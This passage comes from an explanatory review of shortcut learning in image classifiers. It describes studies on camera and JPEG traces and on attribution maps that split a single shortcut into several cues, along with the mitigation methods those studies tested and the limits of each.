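Li and colleagues report that this reduces several shortcuts jointly without strengthening others. That claim can cover only the shortcuts on the list. They argue that no method can remove shortcuts without some prior assumption about what they are. Such a list can easily be incomplete, since researchers had used ImageNet for years before Li and colleagues noticed the carton shortcut.

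### Camera traces

Some shortcuts are invisible, such as the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied these traces, including those of JPEG compression, resizing, aperture and camera model. They correlate with what an image shows. In LAION, for instance, photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

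One experiment tested whether a correlation between class and JPEG compression causes a model to rely on compression. Each ImageNet class was assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. A chosen percentage of images were recompressed with their class's combination, and the rest with a random one. As that percentage rose, a ResNet-50's object recognition depended more on compression. The network also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, although the experiment hadn't manipulated any of these.

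Removing the dependence generalised in the same way. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer $f$ to the output of finished models and trained it against a linear classifier:

1. Freeze $f$ and train the classifier to predict an image's JPEG settings from $f(x)$, where $x$ is the image's representation.
2. Freeze the classifier and train $f$ to make its predictions as uncertain as possible. Two further terms keep $f(x)$ close to $x$ and push apart images with the same JPEG settings.
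3. Repeat both steps.

This made the models less sensitive to JPEG compression and to the other traces, while object recognition stayed level or improved slightly. Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts the finding that reducing one shortcut amplifies others.

The two results may be compatible. JPEG compression and resizing both leave fine pixel patterns, and if a network detects both with the same internal features, it will stop detecting either when it loses those features. The background and the object in UrbanCars are separate parts of the picture, so a network can stop using one and rely on the other instead. The tests on camera traces also don't rule out a shift towards visible shortcuts, because they don't measure reliance on backgrounds or watermarks separately.

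Performance on unusual images improved in many cases. Stojnić and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, which weaken the traces during training. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These edits also discourage reliance on colour and texture, so weakening the traces may account for only part of the gain. The added linear layer sometimes hurt models that had little sensitivity to the traces to begin with, such as DINOv2. Reducing sensitivity may also make networks worse at recognising AI-generated images, since the networks that were more sensitive to the traces were better at this task.

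### One shortcut, several cues

Even a single named shortcut can appear in different places. Achara and colleagues looked for such variation with three networks. One is the network under inspection, another predicts the same label but learned from roughly balanced data, and the third predicts the shortcut feature. For each image they divide the three attribution maps into a grid and rank the cells. Let $u$, $w$ and $v$ be the ranks from the inspected, balanced and shortcut networks. They subtract from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear regression on $w$ predicts, and correlate the remainders:

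$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\mathrm{corr}\big(u-\hat u(w),\;v-\hat v(w)\big).$$

A high value means that the inspected network and the shortcut network rely on similar regions, after accounting for the balanced network. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives a score for the intended task. For each image, the cells' contributions to the two correlations form a pair of maps, and a matrix factorisation sorts the maps of all images into eight recurring patterns.

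The patterns differed in which people they included and how often the network failed. In CelebA, of the ten images that best matched one pattern, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the network got nine of the ten wrong. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, the shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow or on lower regions outside the lungs. When Achara and colleagues ranked new images by the error rate of each image's pattern, the top 20% contained well over 20% of the errors for every dataset and network. Because a shortcut can vary this much, a method that removes one average direction for "sex" or "background" could miss part of it.

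Acting on the maps was less straightforward. Covering the image regions with the highest shortcut scores usually preserved accuracy, but it didn't reliably narrow the gap between groups. On Waterbirds, the gap widened. Achara and colleagues note that a covered image is itself unlike anything in training. They had more success by rescaling the network's internal features at each location $i$ by

$$\gamma_i=(1-s_i)(1+t_i),$$

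where $s_i$ and $t_i$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the location belongs to the shortcut or to the task, after removing the overlap between the two maps. A pure shortcut location disappears and a pure task location counts double. This generally reduced the gap, and maps averaged over a pattern guided it better in most cases than maps of single images or of the whole dataset.

Using the method requires knowing the shortcut feature and having enough balanced data to train the reference network. Someone who has that data could deploy the reference network itself, which had a smaller gap than the inspected network on every dataset. The maps are therefore more useful for finding where an existing model goes wrong than for repairing it.
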